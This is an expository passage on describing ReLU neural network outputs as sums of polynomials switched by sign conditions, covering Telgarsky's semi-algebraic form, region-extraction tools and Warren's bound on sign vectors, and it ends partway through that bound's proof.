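# Describing neural network outputs by polynomial pieces and sign conditions

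## What it means to describe a function by polynomial pieces and sign conditions

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for how much the photograph looks like a cat. A ReLU network, one of the most common kinds, computes its output by alternating two operations. An affine map forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces each result $z$ by $\max(0, z)$, so negative numbers become zero and the others stay the same. Training consists of finding good values for the weights and constants.

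A ReLU network computes its output using only addition, multiplication and comparison with zero, so we can write that output exactly as a finite sum of polynomials, each included only where certain other polynomials have specified signs. Researchers use such descriptions to prove that networks of a given size cannot compute certain functions, to bound how many data points a network can fit, and to check whether a trained network ever produces an output it should not.

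A unit's pre-activation is the number that enters its ReLU, and a hidden layer is one round of ReLU units between input and output. In *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) define depth as the number of hidden layers, but they warn that many others would say a network with one hidden layer has depth two, because its output step also has weights.

### From one unit to the general form

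A polynomial is a sum of terms, each a number times a product of variables. Its degree is the largest number of variables, counting repeats, that any one term multiplies together, so $3x^2y - x + 2$ has degree 3. Affine functions are the polynomials of degree at most 1. The other ingredient is the indicator function $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$, which equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. With these, the ReLU becomes

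$$\max(0,z) = z\cdot\mathbf{1}[z\ge 0].$$

The unit multiplies a polynomial, $z$, by a switch that depends on the sign of a polynomial, which here happens to be $z$ again.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, generalized this to a form that covers most of the units people put into networks. A function $f$ of $k$ real variables is $(t,\alpha,\beta)$-semi-algebraic if it has the form

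$$f(v)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j(v)\,p_j(v),$$

in which every $s_j$ is a switch built from two products of indicators:

$$s_j(v)=\prod_{i\in U_j}\mathbf{1}[q_i(v)\ge 0]\;\cdot\;\prod_{i\in L_j}\mathbf{1}[q_i(v)<0].$$

Here $v$ is a point with $k$ coordinates. The polynomials $q_1,\dots,q_t$, each of degree at most $\alpha$, are used only for their signs, and the polynomials $p_1,\dots,p_m$, each of degree at most $\beta$, supply the values. For each term $j$, the list $L_j$ contains the indices of the $q$'s that must be negative for the term to count, and $U_j$ contains the indices of those that must be at least zero. Every factor in the two products is 0 or 1, so together they multiply $p_j(v)$ by 1 if $v$ meets all the conditions and by 0 otherwise. A $q$ on neither list has no effect on that term, and a term with two empty lists counts everywhere.

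A ReLU unit with pre-activation $\langle a,v\rangle+b$ (the weighted sum of the incoming numbers $v$, plus a constant) needs only one term. Both $q_1$ and $p_1$ equal the pre-activation, $U_1 = \{1\}$, and $L_1$ is empty, so the unit is $(1,1,1)$-semi-algebraic.

### Why the regions are finite in number

The sign vector of a point $v$ lists, for each of the $t$ polynomials $q_i$, whether $q_i(v)$ is negative or at least zero. It has $t$ entries with two options each, so there are at most $2^t$ sign vectors. All the points that share a sign vector form a region. Every point has exactly one sign vector, so the regions fill the whole space without overlapping.

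Each indicator depends on $v$ only through the sign of some $q_i$, and these signs are constant within a region. Each term is therefore either on throughout the region or off throughout it, so $f$ equals the sum of the $p_j$ whose terms are on. That sum is a single polynomial of degree at most $\beta$.

More than one term can be nonzero at the same point. For example, $\max(0,x)+\max(0,y)$ has two terms, with $q_1=p_1=x$ and $q_2=p_2=y$, and four regions, the quadrants of the plane. The polynomial is $x+y$ on the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, and $x$, $y$ or 0 on the others. With $n$ variables, the same kind of sum has $n$ terms and $2^n$ regions, each with a different polynomial, so a short formula can describe a very long list of pieces.

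The bound $2^t$ is often far larger than the actual number of regions. For example, if $q_1=x$ and $q_2=x-1$ on the real line, no $x$ satisfies both $q_1<0$ and $q_2\ge 0$, so only three of the four possible regions are nonempty. Warren's bound is much tighter when $t$ is large compared with the number of variables.

Each condition is strict on one side ($<$) and not on the other ($\ge$), so that a point with $q_i(v)=0$ falls into exactly one region. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, mix the two kinds of inequality for this reason, and mention that some other work records three signs (negative, zero and positive). They place the boundary on the "off" side, while Telgarsky's formula places it on the "on" side. The choice doesn't change a ReLU's output, which is 0 at the boundary either way.

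Telgarsky leaves the number of terms $m$ out of the name $(t,\alpha,\beta)$ because it affects none of his estimates. Every term uses the signs of the same $t$ polynomials, so extra terms create no new boundaries, and a sum of polynomials of degree at most $\beta$ still has degree at most $\beta$. For example, if several sets of breakpoints cut a line into intervals, any intersection of those intervals has its ends at existing breakpoints. One can even rewrite any such function with exactly one term per region. The size of $m$ matters a great deal for storing the formula on a computer, but not for a proof that only counts regions and degrees.

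### Regions in several parts, and functions that jump

A region need not be connected. For example, $q(x)=x^2-1$ is nonnegative for $x\le -1$ and for $x\ge 1$, so these two half-lines form a single region. A function described using only this $q$ must follow the same polynomial on both half-lines. To use a different polynomial on each, the description needs another sign polynomial that distinguishes them, such as $x$. When $\alpha=1$, every region is connected, because each condition picks out a half-space, everything, or nothing, and an intersection of such sets is convex.

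The definition does not require $f$ to be continuous. The threshold function $\mathbf{1}[x\ge 0]$ is $(1,1,0)$-semi-algebraic, with the constant 1 as its only piece, and it jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin. The ReLU has no jump because its polynomial piece, $x$, is zero at the origin, where the sign condition changes. Affine maps and ReLUs are continuous, and so are their compositions, so no ReLU network of any size equals the threshold function exactly. The definition therefore covers a wider class of functions than ReLU networks can compute, and any method for turning a description back into a network has to deal with this difference.

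### The maximum and the decision tree

Many image-recognition networks contain units that return the largest of several numbers. For $r$ numbers $v_1,\dots,v_r$ Telgarsky writes the maximum as

$$\max_i v_i=\sum_{i=1}^{r} v_i\left(\prod_{j<i}\mathbf{1}[v_i>v_j]\right)\left(\prod_{j>i}\mathbf{1}[v_i\ge v_j]\right).$$

Term $i$ is on when $v_i$ is greater than every earlier number and at least as large as every later one. If several numbers tie for the largest, only the term for the earliest is on, so exactly one term is on at every point. If every comparison allowed equality, the formula would add tied maxima together and give 10 as the maximum of 5 and 5.

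For the maximum of three numbers, the sign polynomials are $q_{12}=v_1-v_2$, $q_{13}=v_1-v_3$ and $q_{23}=v_2-v_3$. The term $v_1$ is on when $q_{12}\ge0$ and $q_{13}\ge0$, $v_2$ when $q_{12}<0$ and $q_{23}\ge0$, and $v_3$ when $q_{13}<0$ and $q_{23}<0$. At the point $(2,5,5)$ only $v_2$ is on, and the formula returns 5. Six of the eight conceivable sign vectors occur, one for each ranking of the three numbers with ties broken. There are only three distinct pieces, because the order of the other two numbers does not affect the maximum. Neighboring regions can therefore have the same polynomial, so the number of regions is in general only an upper bound on the number of distinct pieces.

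Telgarsky gives $t=r(r-1)$ polynomials for the maximum of $r$ numbers, but $r(r-1)/2$ are enough because his construction assigns the same polynomial to the pairs $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$. His larger figure is still a valid upper bound, so his proofs still hold.

A decision tree classifies a point by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Suppose a small tree first asks whether $x_1\ge3$ and returns 5 if so. If not, it asks whether $x_2\ge1$, and returns 2 for yes and 7 for no. In the general form this is

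$$5\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_1-3\ge0]+2\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_1-3<0]\,\mathbf{1}[x_2-1\ge0]+7\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_1-3<0]\,\mathbf{1}[x_2-1<0].$$

There is one term per leaf, and its indicators are the conditions on the path to that leaf. The tests are affine and the pieces are constants, so $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, and two sign polynomials suffice. (Telgarsky's general statement sets $t$ to the number of nodes, including leaves, which would be five here.) Boosting, a popular machine learning method, takes a weighted sum of many such trees. The sum has the same form and uses the sign polynomials of all the trees. Unlike the terms of a single tree, its terms overlap, because each tree contributes one term whose conditions hold at any given input.

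### What "semi-algebraic" normally means

In real algebraic geometry, a semi-algebraic set is a set defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". *Non-negative polynomials without hyperbolic certificates of non-negativity* (2025) uses the standard definition from the textbook of Bochnak, Coste and Roy, which allows only the relations $<$ and $=$. This gives the same sets, since $q\ge0$ means that $q=0$ or $-q<0$. Every region above is semi-algebraic.

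"Semi-algebraic function" usually means a function whose graph is a semi-algebraic set, which is a broader class than Telgarsky's. It includes the square root on the non-negative numbers, whose graph is given by $y^2=x$ and $y\ge0$, and $1/x$ away from zero, though neither is a polynomial on each of finitely many regions. Telgarsky admits that his use of the name is "somewhat abused". The difference matters mainly to readers who want to borrow theorems, because results about semi-algebraic functions in general apply to his class, but the properties specific to his class, above all the bound $\beta$ on the degree of the pieces, do not carry over to the general one.

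### Inputs as variables, weights as variables

A network's formula contains both inputs and weights. Either can be $v$, and the two choices give quite different descriptions.

A network with one input $x$ and one hidden unit has output $w\max(0,ax+b)$. If training gives $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $w=3$, the output as a function of $x$ is $6x-3$ where $2x-1\ge0$ and 0 elsewhere, which is two affine pieces on two half-lines. If we instead fix the input at $x=4$ and let the weights vary, the output is $4aw+bw$ where $4a+b\ge0$ and 0 elsewhere. The degree rises from 1 to 2 because $w$ multiplies $a$ and $b$, which are now variables too.

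A second hidden layer also changes the sign conditions. Let the output be $u\max(0,\,w\max(0,ax+b)+c)$. At $x=4$, when the first unit is on, the pre-activation of the second unit is $4aw+bw+c$. This polynomial has degree 2 in the weights, and the boundary where it vanishes is a curved surface. With the weights fixed, the same pre-activation is affine in $x$ on each side of the first unit's threshold, and the boundaries are single points.

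*Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that every ReLU network with fixed weights computes a continuous function that is affine on each cell of a finite division of the input space into polyhedra, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons. Alexandr and Montúfar show that when the data points are fixed and the weights vary, the outputs are multilinear polynomials in the weights on each region of weight space, so no term contains the same weight twice. The degree of these polynomials is the number of hidden layers plus one.

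Their example is a network with two inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and two outputs. An activation pattern records which ReLU units are on and which are off at a given input. This network has five such units, so at most 32 patterns can occur across the input space. It has 23 weights and constants, so its weight space has 23 dimensions, and the regions of that space depend on the data. With two data points, each region fixes one pattern per point, which allows up to 1,024 combinations. Each further data point adds five sign conditions.

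The choice of variables also changes the parameters in Telgarsky's definition. A ReLU unit is $(1,1,1)$-semi-algebraic in its inputs, but $(1,2,2)$-semi-algebraic when its weights also count as variables, because $\langle a,v\rangle$ then multiplies one variable by another. The first choice suits questions about what a given network does across all inputs, while the second suits questions about what an architecture could do on given data if its weights could take any values.

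### Where the method comes from

The weight-space reading is the older of the two. Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, bounded the number of sign vectors a set of polynomials can take, in order to show how poorly polynomials must approximate some continuous functions.

Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, applied that count to learning theory. They considered rules that decide membership by polynomial inequalities in the object's coordinates and the rule's adjustable parameters. One of their examples is a union of $m$ balls in $n$-dimensional space. A point belongs to the union if its squared distance from some center is at most the squared radius, which gives $m$ inequalities of degree 2 in $m(n+1)$ parameters. Once the data points are fixed, the inequalities become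 sign conditions on the parameters alone, and Warren's result limits how many ways the rule can label the data. The argument covers networks whose units compute piecewise polynomials, which excludes the standard sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

Anthony and Bartlett gave the argument its textbook form in *Neural network learning* (1999). They write a unit's activation function as a sum of polynomials times indicators of disjoint intervals, then go through the network layer by layer, dividing the weight space more finely each time. Telgarsky's proof about labelings follows theirs with small changes. He added sign conditions on several variables inside a single unit, so a maximum or a whole decision tree can count as one unit.

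The method is still used well outside ReLU networks. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) applies the theorem from the 1999 book, with credit to Goldberg and Jerrum, to circuits of sigmoid units whose weights are fixed and whose constants can vary. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses a family of classifiers that depend on the input only through a few linear combinations of its coordinates. Without a further restriction, such a family can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, even when the rule applied to those combinations comes from a very simple class. The paper prevents this by requiring the rule to be the indicator of a semi-algebraic set, with limits on the polynomials that define it.

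## Writing the description of a given network

We turn a trained network into a sum of polynomials with sign conditions by fixing its weights, treating the inputs as variables, and working through the network one layer at a time. A ReLU network is more complicated than an affine map only because each unit can be on or off. Once we fix which of the earlier units are on, every value passed to the next layer is an affine function of the inputs that we can write down.

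The procedure keeps a list of branches. A branch consists of some sign conditions on the inputs, plus a formula for the output of each earlier unit that holds wherever those conditions do. At the start there is one branch with no conditions. For each unit in the next layer, and for each branch:

1. Substitute the formulas from the previous layer into the unit's weighted sum. This gives its pre-activation as a polynomial $q$ in the inputs.
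2. Split the branch in two. One half gains the condition $q\ge0$, and there the unit's output is $q$. The other half gains $q<0$, and there the output is 0.
3. Discard a half if no input satisfies all its conditions.

After the last layer, each surviving branch gives one term of the sum, which is its output polynomial multiplied by the indicators of its conditions. Branches with the same polynomial can be merged if a shorter list of conditions covers them together. The same steps work for a unit that takes the maximum of several numbers, with one branch for each number that could be the largest. They also work for hard attention, which copies the input with the highest score, with one branch for each input that could be copied.

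Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, give a recursive version of this procedure and prove by induction that its output matches the network. Their networks end in a unit that computes $\max(0,\min(1,z))$, which has three states instead of two. With 50 hidden units and one such output, splitting without discarding would produce $3\times2^{50}$ branches, or about 3.4 quadrillion. In the random networks they generated, the largest number of branches left after discarding was 1,852, for a network with ten inputs and five hidden layers of ten units.

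So nearly all the branches are empty, and it helps to remove them early, because an empty branch that stays on the list doubles with every later unit. When all the conditions are affine, checking whether a branch is empty is a linear program, the problem of maximizing an affine function subject to affine inequalities, which computers solve quickly. Preto and Finger run this check after every layer. They also compute the minimum and maximum of a unit's pre-activation over the permitted inputs, and don't split on that unit if the sign never changes.

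### A network worked in full

Take a network with two inputs, a hidden layer with three units

$$a=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\qquad b=\max(0,x_2),\qquad c=\max(0,-x_2),$$

and a second hidden layer with a single unit, $y=\max(0,\,a+b-c)$, which is also the output. There is a shortcut to what it computes. Since $b-c$ equals $x_2$ whatever the sign of $x_2$, the sum $a+b-c$ is $\max(0,x_1-x_2)+x_2=\max(x_1,x_2)$, and so $y=\max(0,x_1,x_2)$. The procedure has to reach the same answer without the shortcut.

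The three units of the first layer have eight on/off combinations. No input produces the two in which $b$ and $c$ are both off, because $x_2$ would have to be negative and positive at once. Substituting into $a+b-c$ on the other six gives the following.

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Where | $a+b-c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | $x_1\ge x_2>0$ | $x_1$ |
| on | off | on | $x_2<0,\ x_1\ge x_2$ | $x_1$ |
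| on | on | on | $x_2=0,\ x_1\ge0$ | $x_1+x_2$ |
| off | on | off | $x_2>0,\ x_1<x_2$ | $x_2$ |
| off | off | on | $x_1<x_2<0$ | $x_2$ |
| off | on | on | $x_2=0,\ x_1<0$ | $2x_2$ |

The polynomials $x_1+x_2$ and $2x_2$ look like new cases, but they apply only on the line $x_2=0$, where they have the same values as $x_1$ and $x_2$. So the pre-activation of the last unit is $x_1$ wherever $a$ is on and $x_2$ wherever $a$ is off. The states of $b$ and $c$ no longer matter, and six branches merge into two. Splitting each of these on the sign of the last pre-activation gives four branches, two of which have output 0 and need no term. What remains is

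$$y=x_1\,\mathbf 1[x_1-x_2\ge0]\,\mathbf 1[x_1\ge0]+x_2\,\mathbf 1[x_1-x_2<0]\,\mathbf 1[x_2\ge0].$$

At $(3,1)$ only the first term is nonzero, and the formula returns 3. At $(-1,2)$ only the second term is nonzero, and it returns 2. At $(-1,-2)$ both terms are zero, so it returns 0. In Telgarsky's notation the function is $(3,1,1)$-semi-algebraic, with sign polynomials $x_1-x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_2$.

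### Five different counts for one function

The number of regions in this network depends on what we count. Before simplification, the sign polynomials are $x_1-x_2$, $x_2$, $-x_2$ and $x_1$, if we ignore the two that appear only on the line. Four polynomials have 16 conceivable sign vectors.

Only 8 of them occur. Four are impossible because $x_2$ and $-x_2$ can't both be negative. The other impossible ones are ruled out because the signs of $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2$ sometimes force the sign of $x_1$. For example, if $x_1\ge x_2$ and $x_2>0$, then $x_1$ can't be negative.

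The line $x_2=0$ forms two of the 8 regions, one with $x_1\ge0$ and one with $x_1<0$, because it is the only place where both $x_2$ and $-x_2$ count as at least zero. The other 6 regions have full dimension, meaning that each contains a small disc. If we drop the redundant polynomial $-x_2$, the two regions on the line join their neighbors and exactly 6 sign vectors occur.

| Region | $a,\ b,\ c,\ y$ | Output |
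|---|---|---|
| $x_1\ge x_2>0$ | on, on, off, on | $x_1$ |
| $x_2>x_1\ge0$ | off, on, off, on | $x_2$ |
| $x_2>0>x_1$ | off, on, off, on | $x_2$ |
| $x_1\ge0>x_2$ | on, off, on, on | $x_1$ |
| $0>x_1\ge x_2$ | on, off, on, off | 0 |
| $0>x_2>x_1$ | off, off, on, off | 0 |

The table has six rows but only five activation patterns. Where $a$ is off, the last unit responds to $x_2$, and no unit switches when $x_1$ changes sign. The list of sign polynomials includes $x_1$ because it is needed elsewhere, so the sign conditions also divide the upper left of the plane along $x_1 = 0$, although the network has no boundary there.

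The network has 3 distinct affine pieces. When $x_1$ is positive, crossing $x_2=0$ turns $b$ off and $c$ on, but their contributions cancel and the output stays $x_1$. The two regions with output 0 differ in whether $a$ is on, which has no effect because the last unit is off in both.

Most software counts activation regions of full dimension, so it would report 5 here. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) surveys the published algorithms, including one that returns merged regions as unions of polyhedra. Unions are necessary because merging doesn't always produce a convex set. For example, the function $\min(0,\max(x_1,x_2))$ is 0 on three of the four quadrants, an L-shape that no list of affine inequalities joined by "and" can describe.

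### How many conditions, and of what degree

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) bound the number of conditions that the procedure can need in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. They count predicates, each a single polynomial inequality or equality, for $U$ units whose activation function has $p$ pieces (two for the ReLU). Finding which piece the first unit is in takes $p$ predicates. The second unit's input depends on which piece the first is in, so it takes $p$ more for each of the $p$ cases, for a total of $p+p^2=p(1+p)$. They allow $p(1+p)^{i-1}$ for the $i$-th unit, and these allowances add up to $(1+p)^U-1$. The sign of the output then needs one predicate for each combination of pieces, so the total is less than $2(1+p)^U$.

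For the four units above, this gives a loose bound of $2\times3^4=162$. Counting the same tree directly gives $2+4+8+16=30$ predicates for the states and 16 for the output, or 46 in total. Since "off" is the negation of "on", one polynomial per split is enough, and since $a$, $b$ and $c$ are in the same layer and don't depend on each other, we need at most $3+8=11$ pre-activations. We ended up with three sign polynomials. The looseness has little effect on the final result of Bartlett and colleagues, because the number of predicates enters that result only through its logarithm, but it makes the formula a poor estimate of how long a particular network's description will be.

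With ReLUs and fixed weights, every polynomial in the procedure is affine, at any depth. The degree can grow with depth when the activation function has degree above one. Telgarsky proves, for functions of one variable, that applying a polynomial of degree $\alpha$ to functions whose pieces have degree at most $\gamma$ gives pieces of degree at most $\alpha\gamma$. With an activation of degree $d$, the output of a network with $h$ hidden layers therefore has degree up to $d^h$ in the inputs. For the squared ReLU, $\max(0,z)^2$, this bound is 8 for three hidden layers and 1,024 for ten.

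The boundaries can also be curved. Suppose a first layer computes $u=\max(0,x_1)^2$ and $v=\max(0,x_2)^2$, and the next pre-activation is $u+v-1$. That unit's boundary is an arc of the circle $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$ where both inputs are positive, and the line $x_1=1$ where $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is negative. Linear programs can no longer decide whether a branch is empty, so we would need much slower methods for systems of polynomial inequalities. The extraction tools described below work only on piecewise affine networks.

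When the weights are the variables, the degree grows with depth even for ReLUs. For an activation of degree $d$, Bartlett and colleagues show that the pre-activation of a unit in layer $n$ has degree at most $1+(n-1)d^{n-1}$ in the weights. For $d=2$, this bound is 1, 3 and 9 for the first three layers. The exact degrees are 1, 3 and 7, because each layer multiplies the degree by $d$ and then adds one for its own weights. If the inputs are also variables, the pre-activations in a chain of four units with $d=2$ have degrees 2, 5, 11 and 23.

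### The whole input space or a small box

Describing a network over all possible inputs is often impossible and pointless. Image pixels, for example, lie between 0 and 1, so the network's output for values far outside that range is of no interest. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) enumerates pieces only within a bounded set, because counting them over the whole space quickly takes too much computation as depth, width and the number of inputs grow.

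Many units never switch on a small box. In the example, let $x_1$ range from 1 to 2 and $x_2$ from $-1$ to $0.5$. Then $x_1-x_2$ is at least $0.5$, so $a$ is always on. The last pre-activation is $x_1$, which is at least 1, so $y$ is always on and the output is $x_1$ throughout the box. Only $b$ and $c$ are undecided, meaning that their pre-activations can take either sign on the box.

Restricting the description to a box can greatly reduce the number of regions, though the reduction depends on the network and the box. In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a network with five inputs and a single hidden layer of 16 units, and found 2,684 regions in the box where every input lies between $-1$ and $1$. Over the whole space, a network of that shape has 6,885 regions for almost all choices of weights. The restricted description doesn't cover inputs outside the box.

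### Layered, flat or neither

The formula for $y$ above is flat. It mentions only the inputs, and each term stands by itself. A layered description keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ as variables and gives each its own line:

$$a=(x_1-x_2)\,\mathbf 1[x_1-x_2\ge0],\quad\ldots,\quad y=(a+b-c)\,\mathbf 1[a+b-c\ge0].$$

The length of a layered description grows with the number of units, while the length of a flat description grows with the number of regions. Solvers that check a property without writing out all the pieces start from something like the layered form. The flat form is more useful for finding out what the network does near a certain input, because we can read off a single affine function and the conditions under which it applies.

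There are usually far fewer of those conditions than units. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for a network with $d$ inputs, the average number of inequalities needed to define a region is at most $2d$, whatever the width and depth. The proof assumes that no more than $d$ boundaries meet at any point and that some other coincidences don't occur. These assumptions hold for all weights except a set of measure zero. In their networks with five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units, the average was 9.8 inequalities out of a possible 64. The regions that contained training data tended to have more, in several cases more than $2d$, so a description of the network's behavior on real data will be somewhat longer than one based on the average region.

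Preto and Finger write the function without sign conditions, as a maximum of minimums of its affine pieces. For each region $\Omega_j$ with piece $p_j$, they take the minimum of all pieces that are at least $p_j$ everywhere on $\Omega_j$, and then take the maximum of these minimums over all regions. In the example, each minimum is $p_j$ itself, and the result is $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$.

This works if, for any two regions $\Omega_i$ and $\Omega_j$, some piece lies on or below $p_i$ throughout $\Omega_i$ and on or above $p_j$ throughout $\Omega_j$. Of 1,100 random networks tested, one failed this condition. When a network fails, splitting some of its regions further fixes this. The networks tested were small and had random weights, so it isn't clear that trained networks would pass as often.

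### Which side the boundary belongs to

We can count a pre-activation of exactly zero as on or as off, but we have to use the same rule for every term that involves the same polynomial.

Preto and Finger use closed regions, so neighboring regions overlap along their shared boundary. The network is continuous, so the two pieces agree there, and we can use either one in a list of pieces and regions. These regions don't work for a sum, which would add both pieces together on the boundary.

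Closed conditions also allow degenerate regions. In Preto and Finger's worked example, with both inputs between 0 and 1, one branch has the conditions $\tfrac43x_1-x_2\le0$, $x_1-x_2+\tfrac12\ge0$ and $x_1-x_2+1\ge1$. They describe its region as empty, but it consists of the single point $(0,0)$. The description is still correct because the neighboring piece gives the same value there, but a program that tests for emptiness would keep a useless branch.

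Gaines and Bi use three signs, so every boundary becomes a separate cell. The example then has 11 cells: five sectors, the five rays that separate them, and the origin. Wei and colleagues ignore boundaries, because they have zero volume, and pick a representative point strictly inside each region. This is sensible for counting or drawing regions. Half-open conditions are the simplest that give an exact formula at every input.

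### Tools that extract the exact pieces

Several programs now carry out this procedure. Wei and colleagues' AffineLens follows it closely. Within each region of one layer, it finds the units of the next layer whose boundaries cross that region, then steps from one subregion to the next across those boundaries until it has visited them all. Convolutions are affine maps, as is batch normalization after training, so the program handles both without special treatment. In the worst case, a network with $n$ inputs and $L$ layers of width $w$ requires on the order of $Lw^{nL+1}$ linear programs.

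Gaines and Bi start from the on/off pattern of one input and write down all the inequalities that define its region. For each unit, a linear program then checks whether its inequality bounds the region or follows from the others. If it bounds the region, flipping that unit in the pattern gives the neighboring region's pattern, and the search continues from there.

Berzins (2023) points out in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* that dividing regions one at a time repeats work, because many regions share an edge and the same crossing point is computed for each of them. His program stores only corners and edges. It evaluates the next unit at every corner, and where the two ends of an edge have opposite signs, it places a new corner between them by interpolation. This suits graphics processors and takes seconds for millions of cells, but Berzins considers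 it impractical above eight inputs. The program returns corners, edges and their sign vectors, so anyone who wants a list of inequalities must still derive it from these.

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) built the fastest tool so far that returns the inequalities directly, which they needed to certify that certain control systems are stable. Each region in one layer lies inside exactly one region of the layer before, so the regions form a tree, and processors can work on different parts of it without a shared record of their findings.

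| Tool | Inputs | Hidden units | Set of inputs | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preto and Finger | 10 | 5 layers of 10 | box | 1,852 |
| Wei and colleagues | 4 | 4 layers of 32 | box | 2,294,901 |
| Gaines and Bi | 5 | 4 layers of 16 | whole space | about 5.0 million |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | 8 | 2 layers of 256 | bounded | 6,370,164 |

In one of the largest complete extractions in its paper, Hyperlyve found 6.4 million regions in 940 seconds on a 64-core processor. Two other programs, RPM and Relucent, did not finish the same network within an hour. On a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, Hyperlyve found 39,835 regions in 8 seconds, while RPM took 350 seconds and Relucent took 1,212. The paper's claim that Hyperlyve is over 150 times faster matches the comparison with Relucent on this one network. On the three networks with the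 fewest regions, one of the other two programs was slightly faster.

The number of units is a poor guide to whether extraction will succeed. Yarbrough and colleagues found only 734 regions on a bounded domain for a network with eight inputs and two layers of 64 units. Gaines and Bi searched the whole input space of a network with eight inputs and 128 units, trained to predict house prices, and gave up after 8 million regions. The two networks were also trained differently, so the bounded domain does not explain all of the gap. The number of inputs matters a great deal. Berzins cites a network for reading handwritten digits with only 22 hidden units but 784 inputs, which had about ten million regions and took tens of hours to count.

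Some of these programs fail on networks as simple as the one computing $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$. Its units $b$ and $c$ switch on the same line, so crossing that line flips both signs. A search that flips one sign at a time, starting from $x_1>x_2>0$, finds that the inequalities for $b$ and $c$ imply each other, treats neither as an edge, and stops after two of the five regions. Gaines and Bi's assumption about weights excludes such networks. Training rarely produces exact coincidences, but people build them in deliberately. Yarbrough and colleagues make all the first-layer boundaries pass through the origin and report that RPM returns wrong results on networks of this kind. Their own program flips every unit that shares the boundary.

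Descriptions called exact are also subject to rounding error. Hyperlyve finds the largest ball that fits inside each candidate region and drops the region if the radius is below a small tolerance, so it can miss very thin regions.

For networks that none of these programs can handle, we can still compute the exact pieces along a line. *Expressivity Saturation* moves the input along a straight segment, with its position given by a single number $s$. Within each interval, every pre-activation is an affine function of $s$, so finding where it crosses zero takes one division. Each layer splits the existing intervals at its crossings, without linear programs or emptiness tests.

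## Counting the regions

A list of $t$ sign polynomials has $2^t$ conceivable sign vectors, but once $t$ is much larger than the number of variables, very few of them occur. Lines in the plane show why. Suppose each sign polynomial is affine in two variables, so its boundary is a line, and suppose no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. If we draw the lines one at a time, the $k$-th line crosses the $k-1$ earlier ones at different points. These cut it into $k$ pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The $k$-th line therefore adds $k$ regions, and $m$ lines make

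$$1+(1+2+\dots+m)=1+m+\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

regions. For 100 lines this is 5,051, while $2^{100}$ is about $1.3\times10^{30}$. Parallel lines and multiple crossings only reduce the number.

With $n$ variables the boundaries are hyperplanes. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024), in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, recall that $m$ hyperplanes make at most $\sum_{k=0}^{\min(n,m)}\binom{m}{k}$ regions. They make exactly that many in general position, meaning that any $k\le n$ of them meet in a set of dimension $n-k$ and no more than $n$ meet at any point. This formula gives the earlier figure of 6,885 regions for 16 units and five inputs. When $m\le n$, the sum equals $2^m$ and the naive count is exact. When $m$ exceeds $n$, the maximum grows like $m^n$.

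### Warren's bound

Boundaries are often curved, for example when the weights are the variables, and curved boundaries can cross each other many times. Warren's bound covers this case. If $q_1,\dots,q_m$ are polynomials of degree at most $d$ in $n\le m$ variables, the number $K$ of sign vectors that occur satisfies

$$K\le 2\left(\frac{2emd}{n}\right)^{n},$$

where $e\approx2.718$. The number of polynomials and their degree are in the base, and only the number of variables is in the exponent. Bartlett and colleagues use this form, which slightly improves on Warren's own, and refer to Anthony and Bartlett's textbook for the proof.

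For 100 lines the bound is about 148,000, which is 29 times too large but close enough for most proofs, since they use only the logarithm. For 1,000 polynomials of degree 3 in ten variables, the bound is about $2.7\times10^{32}$, while the naive count is about $10^{301}$. The bound is useless when there are few polynomials relative to the number of variables. Even for affine polynomials, it exceeds the naive count $2^m$ until there are about five times as many polynomials as variables.

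The proof has three steps. We first choose one point in each region and add a small positive constant to every polynomial. If the constants are small enough, the values that were negative at the chosen points stay negative, and those that were zero or more become strictly positive. Every sign vector therefore still occurs, and none of the chosen points lies on a boundary. Any path between two points with different sign vectors must cross a boundary, so the points lie in different connected parts of the space left after removing all the boundaries. Almost every choice of small constants also puts the boundaries in general position.

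We now only need to count the connected parts, and the argument for lines still works. A new boundary adds at most one part for each piece that the earlier boundaries cut it into. Adding the boundaries one at a time therefore gives at most as many parts as there are connected pieces in all intersections of up to $n$ boundaries, counting the whole space as the intersection of zero boundaries. For lines in the plane, these intersections are the plane itself, the $m$ lines and the $m(m-1)/2$ crossing points.

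The last step limits the number of pieces in each intersection. Several polynomials vanish together exactly where the sum of their squares vanishes, and that sum is one polynomial of degree at most $2d$. The surface where it equals a tiny positive number wraps around every piece of the intersection. Each bounded part of this surface has a highest point, where $n-1$ partial derivatives are zero. Together with the equation of the surface, this makes $n$ polynomial equations in $n$ unknowns, and Bézout's theorem limits the number of isolated solutions to the product of the degrees, here at most $(2d)^n$. Allowing for unbounded pieces raises the limit to $2(2d)^n$. So

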